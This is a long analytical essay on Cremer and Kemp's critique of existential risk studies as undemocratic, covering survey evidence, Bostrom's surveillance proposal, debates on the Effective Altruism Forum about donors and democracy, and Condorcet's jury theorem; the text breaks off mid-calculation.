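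Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the approach dominates the field comes partly from citations. In May 2021 Google Scholar listed 1,046 citations for Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 combined, and 24 for a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues that proposed a different framework. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and the older papers did have far longer to collect citations. Bostrom's papers averaged about 39 citations a year each and the 2018 paper 8, a ratio of about five to one rather than 44 to one. A citation also doesn't imply agreement, and *Democratising Risk* itself cites both of Bostrom's papers. Better evidence is that nearly all the field's well-known books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*, share the approach's vision of the future.

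Cremer and Kemp think the neutral-sounding definitions in some of these books can make matters worse. Bostrom's definition states his transhumanism openly, so readers who dislike it can take it into account. Ord leaves "potential" undefined but counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that he doesn't explain why people who never farmed again would have lost their potential, which someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might dispute.

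### How rare its moral views are

Cremer and Kemp rely mainly on two surveys for their claim that few people share these views. One is a 2009 survey of philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. According to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, 220 of 931 philosophers, or 23.6 per cent, accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. Total utilitarians are a subset of utilitarians, who are themselves a subset of consequentialists, so the share of total utilitarians must be smaller still.

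But no moral theory had a majority. Deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, got 25.9 per cent, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, got 18.2 per cent. The rest chose another answer. A field that relied on deontology would have been almost as unrepresentative of philosophers as one that relied on consequentialism. The figures support using several moral theories, but they don't show that utilitarianism is unusually eccentric.

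PhilPapers repeated the survey in 2020. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, report that it covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers and asked 100 questions, up from 30. This time respondents could easily endorse more than one answer. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 30.6 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, but only 21.4 per cent chose it alone. Virtue ethics came first on both measures, with 37 per cent accepting or leaning towards it and 25 per cent choosing it alone.

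PhilPapers warns against comparing the two sets of results directly, because the populations and the rules for answering were different. The figures of 23.6 and 30.6 per cent therefore don't show that support for consequentialism rose. For comparisons over time, PhilPapers counts only single answers and compares similar groups, for example staff at 99 departments in 2009 with staff at 100 similar departments in 2020. Still, the later survey supports the modest claim that most philosophers are not consequentialists.

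For the other survey, the World Transhumanist Association collected 760 responses from its members in 2007. Ninety per cent of the respondents were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33. Because the survey covered only members, it doesn't measure how many other people would agree with the association. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept some or all of transhumanism if asked.

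Philosophers gave mixed answers to questions about some related ideas in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. 64 per cent thought human genetic engineering was permissible, and 45 per cent would choose immortality, while 41 per cent would refuse it. But 54 per cent thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill the person, and only 27 per cent thought the person would survive. 77 per cent would not enter an "experience machine", a hypothetical device that supplies any experiences one likes.

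These answers suggest that parts of the transhumanist outlook are less rare among philosophers than the membership of one association implies. But they don't measure support for transhumanism, because someone can think genetic engineering is permissible without thinking it valuable, and someone who would refuse to have his own brain replaced might welcome new digital people. Neither survey shows what the public thinks, since neither philosophers nor transhumanists are a random sample of humanity.

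### Landemore's elite and the field's influence

Cremer and Kemp also think the field is an elite, using Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that a random draw from the wider population would be unlikely to produce and that has received decision-making powers. The existential risk field clearly meets the first condition, but the staff of almost any university department or a group of nurses would too. The second condition separates an elite from other unusual groups.

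They anticipate the reply that these people are scholars and don't decide anything, and answer that existential risk scholars are gaining influence quickly and on purpose. They cite the UN report, the think tank that advises the British government, and Boris Johnson, who referred to Ord and to existential risks while he was Prime Minister.

These examples show that powerful people listen to the field, but not that any government acted differently as a result, and Cremer and Kemp don't give an example of one that did. Influence also doesn't meet Landemore's definition, which requires decision-making powers. If a mention by a prime minister were enough, many charities and newspaper columnists would be elites too. Cremer and Kemp's reply works better as a warning about the field's future, since an adviser who wants influence may get it, and it would be reasonable to set rules before then.

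The field also fits the everyday meaning of "elite", a small group with a lot of money and power. The funding figures that Cremer and Kemp give include several gifts besides those already described:

- The cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin supported a $25 million programme on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute.
- Open Philanthropy gave over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, which also had money from Elon Musk.
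- Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Some donors also had formal roles. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Musk sat on its advisory board. So Cremer and Kemp were each criticising the rich backers of their own institute.

Donors decide what research gets done, so they are a better example of people with decision-making power than the scholars they pay. That power doesn't show that they dictated any results, and the paper contains no evidence that they did.

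### Whether an unpopular view is an undemocratic one

Cremer and Kemp's argument centres on the claim that it is undemocratic to tie a subject affecting all of humanity to "a niche belief system championed mainly by an unrepresentative, powerful minority". This claim combines two complaints, that the belief is rare and that its supporters are powerful, and only the second has much to do with democracy.

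Relying on a view isn't necessarily undemocratic just because few people share it. Suppose a fair and open citizens' assembly heard all the evidence and reached a conclusion that almost nobody had held at the start. The conclusion would be unrepresentative of public opinion, but the assembly would have reached it democratically. Conversely, if most people in the world became convinced total utilitarians tomorrow, while the same donors kept paying the same scholars to advise the same ministers, the techno-utopian approach would be representative, but the public would have no more say than before.

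The fact that extinction would affect everyone doesn't strengthen the case. Cancer affects a large share of humanity, and nobody thinks an oncologist acts undemocratically by pursuing a theory that most people have never heard of. Democracies also protect unpopular opinions, partly because some of them turn out to be right. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that whether a view is representative has no bearing on whether it is true.

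The argument needs another premise, perhaps that a small group should not have privileged influence over decisions that bind everyone when its advice depends on values that others reject and have no fair chance to challenge. This premise is plausible, and the theories of equality in the previous section would support it, but like those theories, it doesn't apply to ordinary scholarship. Applying it to existential risk studies would also require better evidence of influence than a few mentions in speeches and reports.

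Cremer and Kemp have another objection to relying on one rare view, which is that it is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is true. This would be a good objection even in a dictatorship. Some scholars in the field have tried to deal with it by weighting each theory by how likely they think it is to be true, but total utilitarianism tends to win anyway. For example, suppose someone gives total utilitarianism a 1 per cent chance of being right and gives 99 per cent to a view that counts only people now alive. On Matheny's figure, the future people lost to extinction would weigh

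$$0.01 \times 10^{16} = 10^{14}$$

lives, while everyone now alive would weigh about $0.99 \times 8 \times 10^{9}$, or roughly eight billion. A theory this person thinks is almost certainly false would outweigh the other by more than ten thousand to one. The calculation assumes that a life counts for the same amount in both theories, and philosophers dispute whether theories can be compared like this. But it shows that taking moral uncertainty seriously doesn't automatically give other people's values much weight.

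### The objection to the Long Reflection

Ord's proposal in *The Precipice* seems to avoid imposing anyone's idea of a good future. He suggests that humanity should first reach "existential security" by reducing existential risks to a minimum, and could then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Under this plan, people who disagree about the ideal future can still cooperate now, since they all need humanity to survive long enough to have the discussion.

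Cremer and Kemp reply that this is the wrong order. If an existential risk is a threat to our potential, and we won't work out what that potential is until later, we can't yet list all the risks or know when we have reduced them enough for the discussion to start. Keeping every option open doesn't solve this, because some options are dystopias that Ord wants to rule out, and ruling them out requires a view about what is valuable.

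They concede that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good futures. But people can work to prevent extinction without ranking the futures it would rule out, just as a family can fireproof its house without agreeing on what to do with the rest of their lives. The objection therefore largely spares Ord's plan for preventing extinction, but it is a serious problem for the rest of his definition.

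The charge that the field is undemocratic is most serious when protecting one future means giving up another. A transhumanist sees danger in slowing technological progress, while many other people see it in speeding progress up. Cremer and Kemp say that *The Precipice* recommended research into making advanced AI safe instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Following that recommendation means making a large choice about humanity's future before the Long Reflection has begun.

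Ord could answer that a halt is impractical, which would make this a judgement about politics rather than values. Cremer and Kemp are suspicious of that answer because scholars of existential risk are often more willing to stop dangerous research in biology. They suggest the difference may be that AI, unlike experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, is central to the techno-utopian future. They also mention the simpler explanation that bans may seem more feasible in biology. They haven't seen a convincing case for it, but they offer little evidence for their own explanation.

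### Dangerous responses to danger

Measures against a risk can also do harm, which Cremer and Kemp call response risk. The idea comes from climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change counts responses as one part of a risk, along with the hazard, who is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the Earth. But if a war stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly, probably with catastrophic effects.

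Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach is especially prone to this problem. Ord's best guess for the risk of human extinction from natural causes is at most 0.05 per cent a century, while his figure for existential catastrophe from all causes is one in six. The second figure is more than 300 times the first, and although they don't measure quite the same thing, most of the difference comes from technology. Cremer and Kemp ask why the field so rarely considers stopping dangerous technologies. Many scholars think it can't be done and prefer to speed up protective technologies and slow down harmful ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell decades ahead which is which. They also point to a 1976 treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon. It followed a US attempt to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and it seems to have curtailed research. The treaty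 is limited evidence that states could stop a technology that companies expect to be very profitable.

Bostrom's definition also rules out a permanent halt as a safe option, however dangerous the technology. He accepted this in 2002, when he wrote that without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risk would "be nil".

The main example of a dangerous response is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He considers inventions that would destroy civilisation by default, which he calls black balls. Cremer and Kemp list four kinds of threat:

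- weapons of mass destruction that are easy to get and use
- weapons that let a state attack first without fear of retaliation
- experiments with a catastrophic side effect that nobody foresaw or that seemed unlikely
- technologies that do a little damage each time someone uses them, until the total is a global catastrophe

Bostrom's remedy combines worldwide surveillance, preventive policing and stronger global governance. Everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. "Freedom officers" would monitor the tags and could send drones or police to stop someone before he did harm. Cremer and Kemp warn that this system could produce lasting authoritarian rule, and that an aspiring autocrat could cite the argument for such a system. They add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

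Bostrom's defenders could say that he was discussing a hypothetical, and that most people would accept more surveillance than they would today if anyone with a kitchen could destroy a city. Cremer and Kemp answer that he published in a policy journal, included a box headed "Policy Implications" and promoted the idea in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. In the box, he notes that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to exist before the invention did. That is a fair reply to the claim that the paper was only a thought experiment. But Cremer and Kemp go further than their evidence when they call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". In the passages they quote, he says what a civilisation-destroying invention would require and asks influential readers to consider it.

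Expected value calculations make the worry more general. Suppose a policy would kill a billion people but slightly reduce the risk of extinction. On Matheny's figure, the policy would break even if it reduced the risk by

$$\frac{10^{9}}{10^{16}} = 10^{-7},$$

or one in ten million. Cremer and Kemp don't think most people in the field would want this. Their point is that others could misuse the reasoning, as Stalin misused Marx.

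Their historical evidence is about governments. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without prosecution, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of nuclear war led to much more secrecy and to the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. One study of natural disasters found that more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. This is good evidence that governments use fear to expand their powers. But existential risk scholars didn't cause any of these expansions, so the evidence shows only what might happen to their ideas.

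### Why they want democracy

Cremer and Kemp treat democracy as a matter of degree. Procedures are more democratic the more inclusive they are and the more equally they distribute power. By this definition, "existential risk studies is undemocratic" should mean that the field is not democratic enough, but Cremer and Kemp don't specify how democratic it would have to be.

Their first reason for democracy is that avoiding extinction and choosing a future are communal projects. Scholars who claim to study humanity's future need compelling arguments for leaving out some of humanity's views. Like Waldron's and Christiano's theories, this reason doesn't depend on whether the public judges well. It is also their strongest reason for giving the public a say in decisions. It is weaker for research, because leaving a view out of one paper doesn't stop anyone from defending it in another.

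"Democratising Risk" also argues that democratic groups reach better answers. It relies on Landemore's work and on a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page about diverse groups of problem solvers. If that result doesn't carry over to real politics, this argument fails but the first is unaffected.

Finally, Cremer and Kemp argue that democracy works as a safety mechanism. They find it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia. Voters would also resist policies that might kill many of them. That seems right, but self-interest gives a country's voters no reason to reject a policy whose victims would all be foreigners or people not yet born.

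Cremer and Kemp's own historical examples also fit poorly with their case for democracy. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, and the president's nuclear authority developed in a country with regular elections, so elections alone evidently don't stop frightened governments from creating such powers. Cremer and Kemp can answer that existing democracies are deeply imperfect, as they say themselves, and that citizens who had time to deliberate might have chosen differently. In that case, the protection comes from careful deliberation, which a state that only holds elections may lack.

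### What the recommendations would change

Cremer and Kemp end with four recommendations. The last has two parts, which affect different things, so the table lists them separately.

| Recommendation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Analyse extinction risk separately from the ethics of extinction and of different societies | How the field defines and assesses risks |
| State moral and factual assumptions openly | How the field defines and assesses risks, and how well governments can judge its advice |
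| Adopt newer methods from climate science and disaster studies | How the field assesses risks |
| Bring in people who think differently | Who does the research |
| Put policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of citizens | What advice reaches governments, and the final decision if the citizens' verdict is binding |

The first three recommendations would probably improve the field's scholarship, but a small group of Oxford philosophers could carry them out without consulting anyone else. Only the assemblies would give ordinary citizens a formal say. Recruiting more widely falls in between, because it would bring in more views but still leave most people out.

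Cremer and Kemp make no recommendation on funding, which is odd because they use the field's billionaires as evidence that it is elitist. They mention avoiding conflicts of interest as one way to make better predictions, but don't explain how to avoid them. A more diverse group of researchers could still depend on the same few donors. The proposal for assemblies is also unclear about who "ordinary citizens" are. British citizens might approve a policy for the British government, but if they are consulted because they will bear the risk, people in other countries often have the same claim to be consulted.

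### The 2024 version and the field today

The 2024 book version leaves the argument almost unchanged, but replaces the abstract with a blunter list of "Highlights". In the 2021 abstract, Cremer and Kemp write that existing approaches "perhaps even run the risk of increasing harm". In the Highlights, they write that the field currently "poses a high level of 'response risk'". They also base the charge of being undemocratic partly on the claim that the techno-utopian approach is aligned with the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk. That would be a more serious charge than holding unusual opinions, because it would give people a reason to distrust the field's advice even when they shared the values behind it. But the chapter adds no new evidence that donors' interests have changed what scholars conclude.

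Cremer and Kemp's other notable change is to "existential ethics", their name for the ethics of different forms of society. In 2021 it covered how good various futures would be and how they relate to human potential, and in 2024 they added how societies should be structured now. They also suggest, in the main text rather than a footnote, that scholars could begin by identifying dystopias that most moral theories reject, without first agreeing on what humanity's potential is. This is a sensible approach, and it brings them closer to Ord than their criticism of the Long Reflection suggests.

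They didn't update the facts for the book. The chapter still gives Open Philanthropy's grants as of December 2021 and citation counts from May 2021. It calls Boris Johnson Prime Minister, though he left office in 2022, and it uses the 2009 figure of 23.6 per cent, although the results of the later survey were available. Its account of the field's money and influence therefore describes 2021. Premise 4 depends on how much influence the field has when someone makes the argument, so anyone who uses it in 2026 needs newer evidence. The objections to Bostrom's and Ord's definitions don't have this problem, because they depend on what the two philosophers wrote.

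## The first replies, 2021 to 2022

When Cremer and Kemp released the paper, Cremer announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and readers left 313 comments. In her post she went further than the paper, calling for breaking up the big funding bodies, making their decisions transparent and allowing "bottom-up control over how funding is distributed". Commenters were therefore arguing about both the paper's proposal to let the public deliberate on policy and Cremer's further proposal to take control of grants away from a few rich donors.

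Some readers couldn't tell what democratising research would involve. AdamGleave, who recommends grants, wrote that he was still unsure, and assumed that nobody wanted random juries of citizens to take part. The most persistent critic on this subject was John Halstead, who had written his doctoral thesis on democracy. (The forum now shows his comments as anonymous, but other commenters refer to him by name.) He asked whether the same complaints applied to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors he described as disproportionately white, well-educated Western men, and whether a citizens' assembly should replace it.

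Cremer answered that the paper never proposed replacing experts with citizens, and that many countries run climate assemblies alongside the IPCC. Others pointed out that the IPCC draws its authors from all over the world and works by consensus. Halstead conceded that the case was less clear-cut than he had first suggested, but he had more success with his questions about money.

### Giving the money to a government

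Halstead argued that if decisions about which risks to take should be democratic, then anyone who wants to do good should give the money to their own government and let it decide, which few people would want. That would end private giving on climate change, which he put at $5 billion to $9 billion a year. In the United States, unelected rich people spend a lot of money promoting the climate policies they prefer. On this reasoning, the money should go to politicians, who at least have to win elections.

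Cremer replied that democracy is more than a government that lets people vote every so often. Davidmanheim, who defended the paper on this point although he disagreed with much of it, added that democracy comes in degrees. A donor who let the IPCC guide his climate spending might be acting more democratically than one who gave the money to the US government, because the climate affects everyone but only Americans elect that government.

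Halstead then returned to the paper's definition, which comes from Landemore and requires equal power over decisions as well as deliberation. He thought equal power implied majority voting, a lottery among votes or a body chosen by lot. The IPCC has none of these. He was right about the definition, but it describes an ideal, and a donor can move closer to it without handing everything to a finance ministry. This answer doesn't establish how far the donor should go, however, since a billionaire who consults a dozen strangers before making a grant has also become slightly more democratic.

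Other commenters questioned whether governments deserved the money. JamesÖz thought politicians were too short-sighted and too open to vested interests to represent the public well. He also thought existential risk differed from schools or hospitals because it concerns the whole of humanity. Guy Raveh partly accepted Halstead's conclusion. He called individual philanthropy undemocratic, and worried that it takes pressure off governments while replacing only a fraction of what they could do. But he still wanted independent organisations to keep governments in check, because each government represents only its own population.

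The remaining option was a global assembly, and Halstead asked whether Open Philanthropy should set one up and let it spend the foundation's money by majority vote. JamesÖz liked this as an experiment. The foundation's researchers could give evidence, and if their arguments for unusual priorities were strong, they should be able to persuade a random group of people. Halstead expected that such a group would give less to work on AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. An assembly told to protect the long-term future might give more, but he thought setting its aims in advance would be undemocratic.

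JamesÖz had good answers to both points. Every citizens' assembly starts with a question that someone else has chosen. And a fall in spending on AI would count against the assembly only if the present level of spending were correct, which is disputed. But neither man had evidence of what an assembly would do with a foundation's budget, so they were left with different guesses.

Mau also pointed out that only governments or the foundations themselves had the legal power to break up the foundations. Cremer's plan therefore amounted to asking two very rich people to give most of their money to philanthropists who didn't share their values. A later forum post against some of her proposals, which the podcast Critiques of EA (2023) lists beside an interview with her, is titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Both points are true, and they are good reasons to expect that the plan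 won't happen. But they don't settle whether it should, because someone can legally own a fortune and still have more influence over public decisions than anyone ought to have in a society of equals.

### Independent central banks

Halstead also asked Cremer what she thought of independent central banks, which seem to get better results by being less democratic. An elected government has a reason to cut interest rates before an election, because employment rises quickly and inflation follows later. Workers and firms that expect this may raise wages and prices early. Central bankers who don't have to win elections can more credibly promise low inflation. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, though not measurably better growth or employment.

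If independence is acceptable there, a critic of existential risk studies needs to explain why independent experts and donors are unacceptable elsewhere. Halstead named effective philanthropy as another case where an undemocratic procedure can do better, because voters may share the same biases. (How much such biases damage a group's judgement is a separate question.)

The comparison works less well for donors than for central banks, because governments give central banks their independence and can take it back. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. Parliament gave the Bank this power in 1998 and could revoke it. The Bank publishes its reasons, and anyone can compare the inflation figures with the target. No parliament set Open Philanthropy's aims, and none can change them by amending its mandate.

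Halstead could reply that legislatures delegate to donors too, since they write charity law and could tighten it. That is true, but the delegation is very loose. Charity law lets a foundation choose among thousands of purposes, and nobody publishes regular figures for the risk of human extinction as they do for inflation. The central bank is a poor model for a private foundation, though a good one for an expert agency on pandemics or dangerous AI that answers to a legislature. Cremer and Kemp have no obvious reason to oppose such an agency.

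Not everyone accepts that independence is enough, even for central banks. Interest rates and lending policies affect who can buy a house and which industries grow, so a central bank makes political choices even if it looks only at prices. The proposed European Credit Council is one response. It would bring more deliberation to credit policy without ending the central bank's independence. If that can work, experts may be able to listen to the public and stay independent.

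### Neglected causes and risky grants

Davidmanheim defended Cremer and Kemp's understanding of democracy but strongly disagreed with them about its uses. He thought that choosing grants democratically, including by consensus, would make "hits-based giving" impossible and was incompatible with finding neglected causes. In hits-based giving, a funder accepts that most grants will fail because a few may be extremely successful.

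Suppose, for example, that ten projects each cost $1 million and each has a one in ten chance of doing $50 million worth of good. A funder who supports all ten spends $10 million and can expect $50 million of benefit. But if each project has one enthusiastic supporter on a panel of ten and the other nine members think it is far-fetched, a majority vote rejects every project, and so does a consensus rule unless the nine give way.

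Public bodies also have to explain their failures. If the ten projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

or about one in three. A private donor can shrug this off. An official who had spent $10 million of public money with nothing to show for it would have a harder time, even though the decision had been a good one.

Neglected causes pose a similar problem. A cause usually lacks money because few people think it matters, so a vote held today would tend to leave it neglected. Existential risk research was such a cause in 2002.

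This is a strong objection to voting on individual grants, but democratic control can take other forms. Davidmanheim limited the objection to funding, not governance. An assembly could decide how much to spend on pandemics, rule out certain kinds of research and leave individual grants to specialists. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA already works somewhat like this. Congress votes on its budget, and its programme managers have wide freedom to support projects that will probably fail. The panel of ten could also give each member $1 million to spend alone, and all ten projects would then go ahead.

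Cremer didn't say in the announcement which decisions she wanted people lower down to control. A commenter who asked her to explain liked the idea of combining small donors' preferences, but wanted this to supplement large donors with specialist knowledge rather than replace them. That would keep some of the risky grants and reduce the large donors' power only a little.

Halstead also thought that deferring to majorities had a bad moral record. A few hundred years ago, most people held terrible views about women, animals and people of other races. He asked whether Bentham, Mill and Benjamin Lay, an early campaigner against slavery, should have kept quiet because most people disagreed with them. A user called anonea2021 answered that the complaint was about a minority opinion that billionaires promote and that reinforces their existing power, not about minority opinions in general. The user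 added that Bentham, by contrast, wanted to give other people more choice at no benefit to himself.

That is a better complaint, but it needs evidence that the spending reinforces existing power. Guy Raveh said that the money goes mostly to wealthy Western organisations and could have gone to the global poor. Halstead replied that the results matter more than the salaries, and that preventing the next pandemic would help the poor a great deal, since Covid had pushed millions of people into extreme poverty. He seems right about the salaries, provided the work succeeds. Raveh answered that the payments are certain, while expecting the benefits requires believing in the work, and that nobody outside the field chose to take that chance.

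### Votes for people not yet born

A commenter called Rubi asked why Cremer and Kemp's paper did not contain "a single mention" of how hard it is to include future generations. Cremer replied that answering every possible counterargument was too much to ask and would have made a long paper longer. Rubi answered that this one was among the most obvious. That is hard to dispute, especially since Cremer told readers that she and Kemp were both longtermists, though probably not of the techno-utopian kind.

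Mau used the omission to argue that people who reject strong longtermism are, in one sense, the undemocratic ones, because they favour a privileged present generation and leave future generations without representation. Mau made a similar case for total utilitarianism, suggesting that rival moral views tend not to give everyone equal weight in decisions.

Numbers show how much this would change. Give each of Matheny's $10^{16}$ future people one vote, along with the eight billion people now alive. The living would then hold

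$$\frac{8 \times 10^{9}}{10^{16} + 8 \times 10^{9}} \approx 8 \times 10^{-7}$$

of the votes, or fewer than one in a million. Giving each future person only a thousandth of a vote would raise the living to about 0.08 per cent.

Someone would have to cast future people's votes for them by guessing what they want, and small differences in the guess would outweigh everyone else's opinion. Suppose the guess is that future people would favour a policy by 51 per cent to 49. Their majority would be 2 per cent of $10^{16}$, or $2 \times 10^{14}$ votes. That is 25,000 times the number of people alive, so the policy would pass even if every living person voted against it.

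A rule that looks like the widest possible democracy would therefore give almost all power to whoever spoke for the unborn, because counting people's interests is different from giving them power. A good parent counts a baby's interests equally with her own but still makes all the decisions. Total utilitarianism also counts everyone's interests equally, but it doesn't say who should add them up, so a dictator could follow it perfectly without asking anyone's opinion. Mau is right that the theory is impartial, but that doesn't make it democratic.

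Mau also compared the critics' charge to calling Reconstruction undemocratic. After the American Civil War, the Union imposed military governments on the defeated Southern states to protect the rights of African Americans. This overrode local majorities but corrected a worse exclusion. The comparison rightly shows that a majority can leave out people who should count. But the freed slaves were alive, and under Reconstruction Black men voted, held office and could say what they wanted. Someone who overrides the present public for the sake of people in the year 3000 can't show that those future people agree with him.

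Rubi's question still applies to the paper, because the distinction also counts against it. Eight billion people could share power equally and still vote to leave their descendants an unliveable planet. A democracy can reduce this danger by considering future people's interests without giving anyone extra votes on their behalf. Wales, for example, has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but has no vote in the Welsh parliament. This protects future people much less than $10^{16}$ ballots would, but the public can still remove the people who make the final decision.

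Mau also considered people alive today, arguing that a moral view that dominates a small research field won't automatically dominate politics, because policymaking in a modern democracy draws in many groups. On this account, a field full of longtermists is just a case of specialisation. The commenter jchen1 replied that specialisation becomes less acceptable as the stakes for everyone else rise, and gave worldwide surveillance as the example. The two positions can be combined by letting specialists develop a proposal for surveillance, provided that the other groups have a real chance to stop it.

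### What philosophers say about philanthropy

Political philosophers were arguing about rich donors before Cremer and Kemp wrote. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich describes large foundations as an exercise of private power over public life. A foundation has no customers who can shop elsewhere and no voters who can remove its trustees. It can also last forever, following instructions its donor wrote generations ago.

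The public even helps to pay. If a donor can deduct a gift from income taxed at 40 per cent, giving away $100 million costs him $60 million and the government $40 million in lost tax. He alone decides where the whole sum goes. Someone too poor to pay income tax gets no such help with a gift of $20.

Halstead mentioned Reich as a critic who wants governments to spend the money, but Reich thinks foundations can be justified by discovery. Politicians look to the next election and companies to their profits, so neither has much reason to try an uncertain idea that might take decades to work. Foundations can test such ideas, and the public can then adopt the ones that succeed. This argument seems to support funding existential risk research. But it justifies the experiment only if the public later gets to judge the results, and a foundation that pays for both research and lobbying to put the findings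 into practice is partly avoiding that judgement.

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that philanthropy can do good and still put donors above their fellow citizens, either by giving them too much influence over common affairs or by treating recipients as unable to judge what is good for them. On her view, saving lives doesn't fully answer this complaint. If a town's only library depends on one family's donations, the library may be excellent, but residents have to stay on good terms with the family.

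Ted Lechterman makes a related argument in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022). He thinks citizens should decide as equals on the main terms of their life together, and that donors who take over these decisions deprive them of that role even when the donors choose well. If he is right, a benefactor who quietly decided how a country should prepare for pandemics would have wronged its citizens, however good the preparations were.

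Halstead replies that few theorists of democracy endorse these criticisms of philanthropy. That seems right for ordinary gifts, since a donor who buys malaria nets coerces nobody. Anyone who judges procedures by their results may even prefer a well-informed donor to a badly informed legislature. But Cohen's theory does count against a donor who pays for most of the research and advice on a public question, and Christiano's demand for a visibly equal say supports the same objection.

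Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the money funds. A grant to study how volcanoes might disrupt harvests is close to the malaria nets, while a grant to a think tank that drafts legislation is closer to a campaign contribution. Existential risk donors fund both, so a general judgement of philanthropy, favourable or not, will be wrong about some of their grants.

### How funders responded

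Cremer and Kemp had feared that criticising prominent effective altruists would cost them or their institutions funding, and Cremer wrote that senior scholars had warned them of this. Several funders replied publicly. A commenter called Nick wrote that such criticism wouldn't count against anyone in any funding decision he made. Another agreed, and added that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of smaller donors, said it was interested in funding critiques. Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to fund detailed criticism of longtermism or help people find support for it, and gave out his email address.

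A commenter who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for three years thought the fears were unwarranted, because Kemp's institute didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database and so the foundation had no grant to withdraw. This was a fair point about Kemp, but Open Philanthropy was a large funder of Cremer's institute.

The replies were generous, and they are some evidence that these funders did not intend to punish anyone. They are weaker evidence about what researchers can safely say, because a researcher with few possible employers has to consider how funders might feel in five years as well as what they promise today. Saunders-Hastings's argument applies here too, since a scholar who needs a donor's tolerance to criticise the donor still depends on that donor. Independent funding, or a grant that nobody can cancel because of its conclusions, would protect researchers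 better than generous replies do.

Dependence on a few donors soon caused a different problem. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and effective altruism lost one of its largest sources of money. MacAskill said afterwards that he had been wrong to give reforms a low priority. Cremer, who posts on the forum as CarlaZoeC, wrote that it would be ridiculous to blame him alone, but that he could easily have made sure something happened. She also found it annoying that it had taken a collapse. FTX's failure strengthened her case for more funders more than it strengthened the case for democracy, because relying on ten independent billionaires would be safer than relying on one but wouldn't give the public any more say.

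## Whether diverse groups judge better than experts

Cremer and Kemp write that if there is a right path into the long-term future, democratic procedures have the "best shot" at finding it. Their claim rests on Hong and Page's model of problem-solving and on the argument for democracy that Landemore built on that model. This section starts with an older and simpler mathematical form of the idea that many heads are better than one.

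### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* presents it, his theorem concerns a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are independent, so one voter being right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

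Suppose there are three voters, and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is $0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$. The same calculation for larger groups gives these chances of a correct majority:

| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
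| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | about 75% | about 25% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

Asking more people helps only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. If most people are wrong about something, asking more of them makes a wrong answer more likely.

The theorem also doesn't imply that crowds beat experts. One person who is right 80 per cent of the time is more reliable than a majority vote of eleven independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. It takes seventeen such voters to do better. Adding weaker voters to a good committee can also make it worse. Three experts at 80 per cent produce a correct majority 89.6 per cent of the time, but adding two people who guess at random lowers that to 82.4 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such differences in competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable.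 It adds that the people who design a committee often can't tell who the weaker members would be, which is a reason to be cautious about excluding anyone.

### What shared evidence does to a vote

Independence is a much stronger condition than it sounds. People who vote in secret and have never met can still make the same mistake if they read the same newspaper or learned the same method at university.

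Suppose all the voters rely on one report, which is sound four times out of five. When it is sound, each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, and when it is misleading, 20 per cent. Each voter's overall chance of being right is then

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.6,$$

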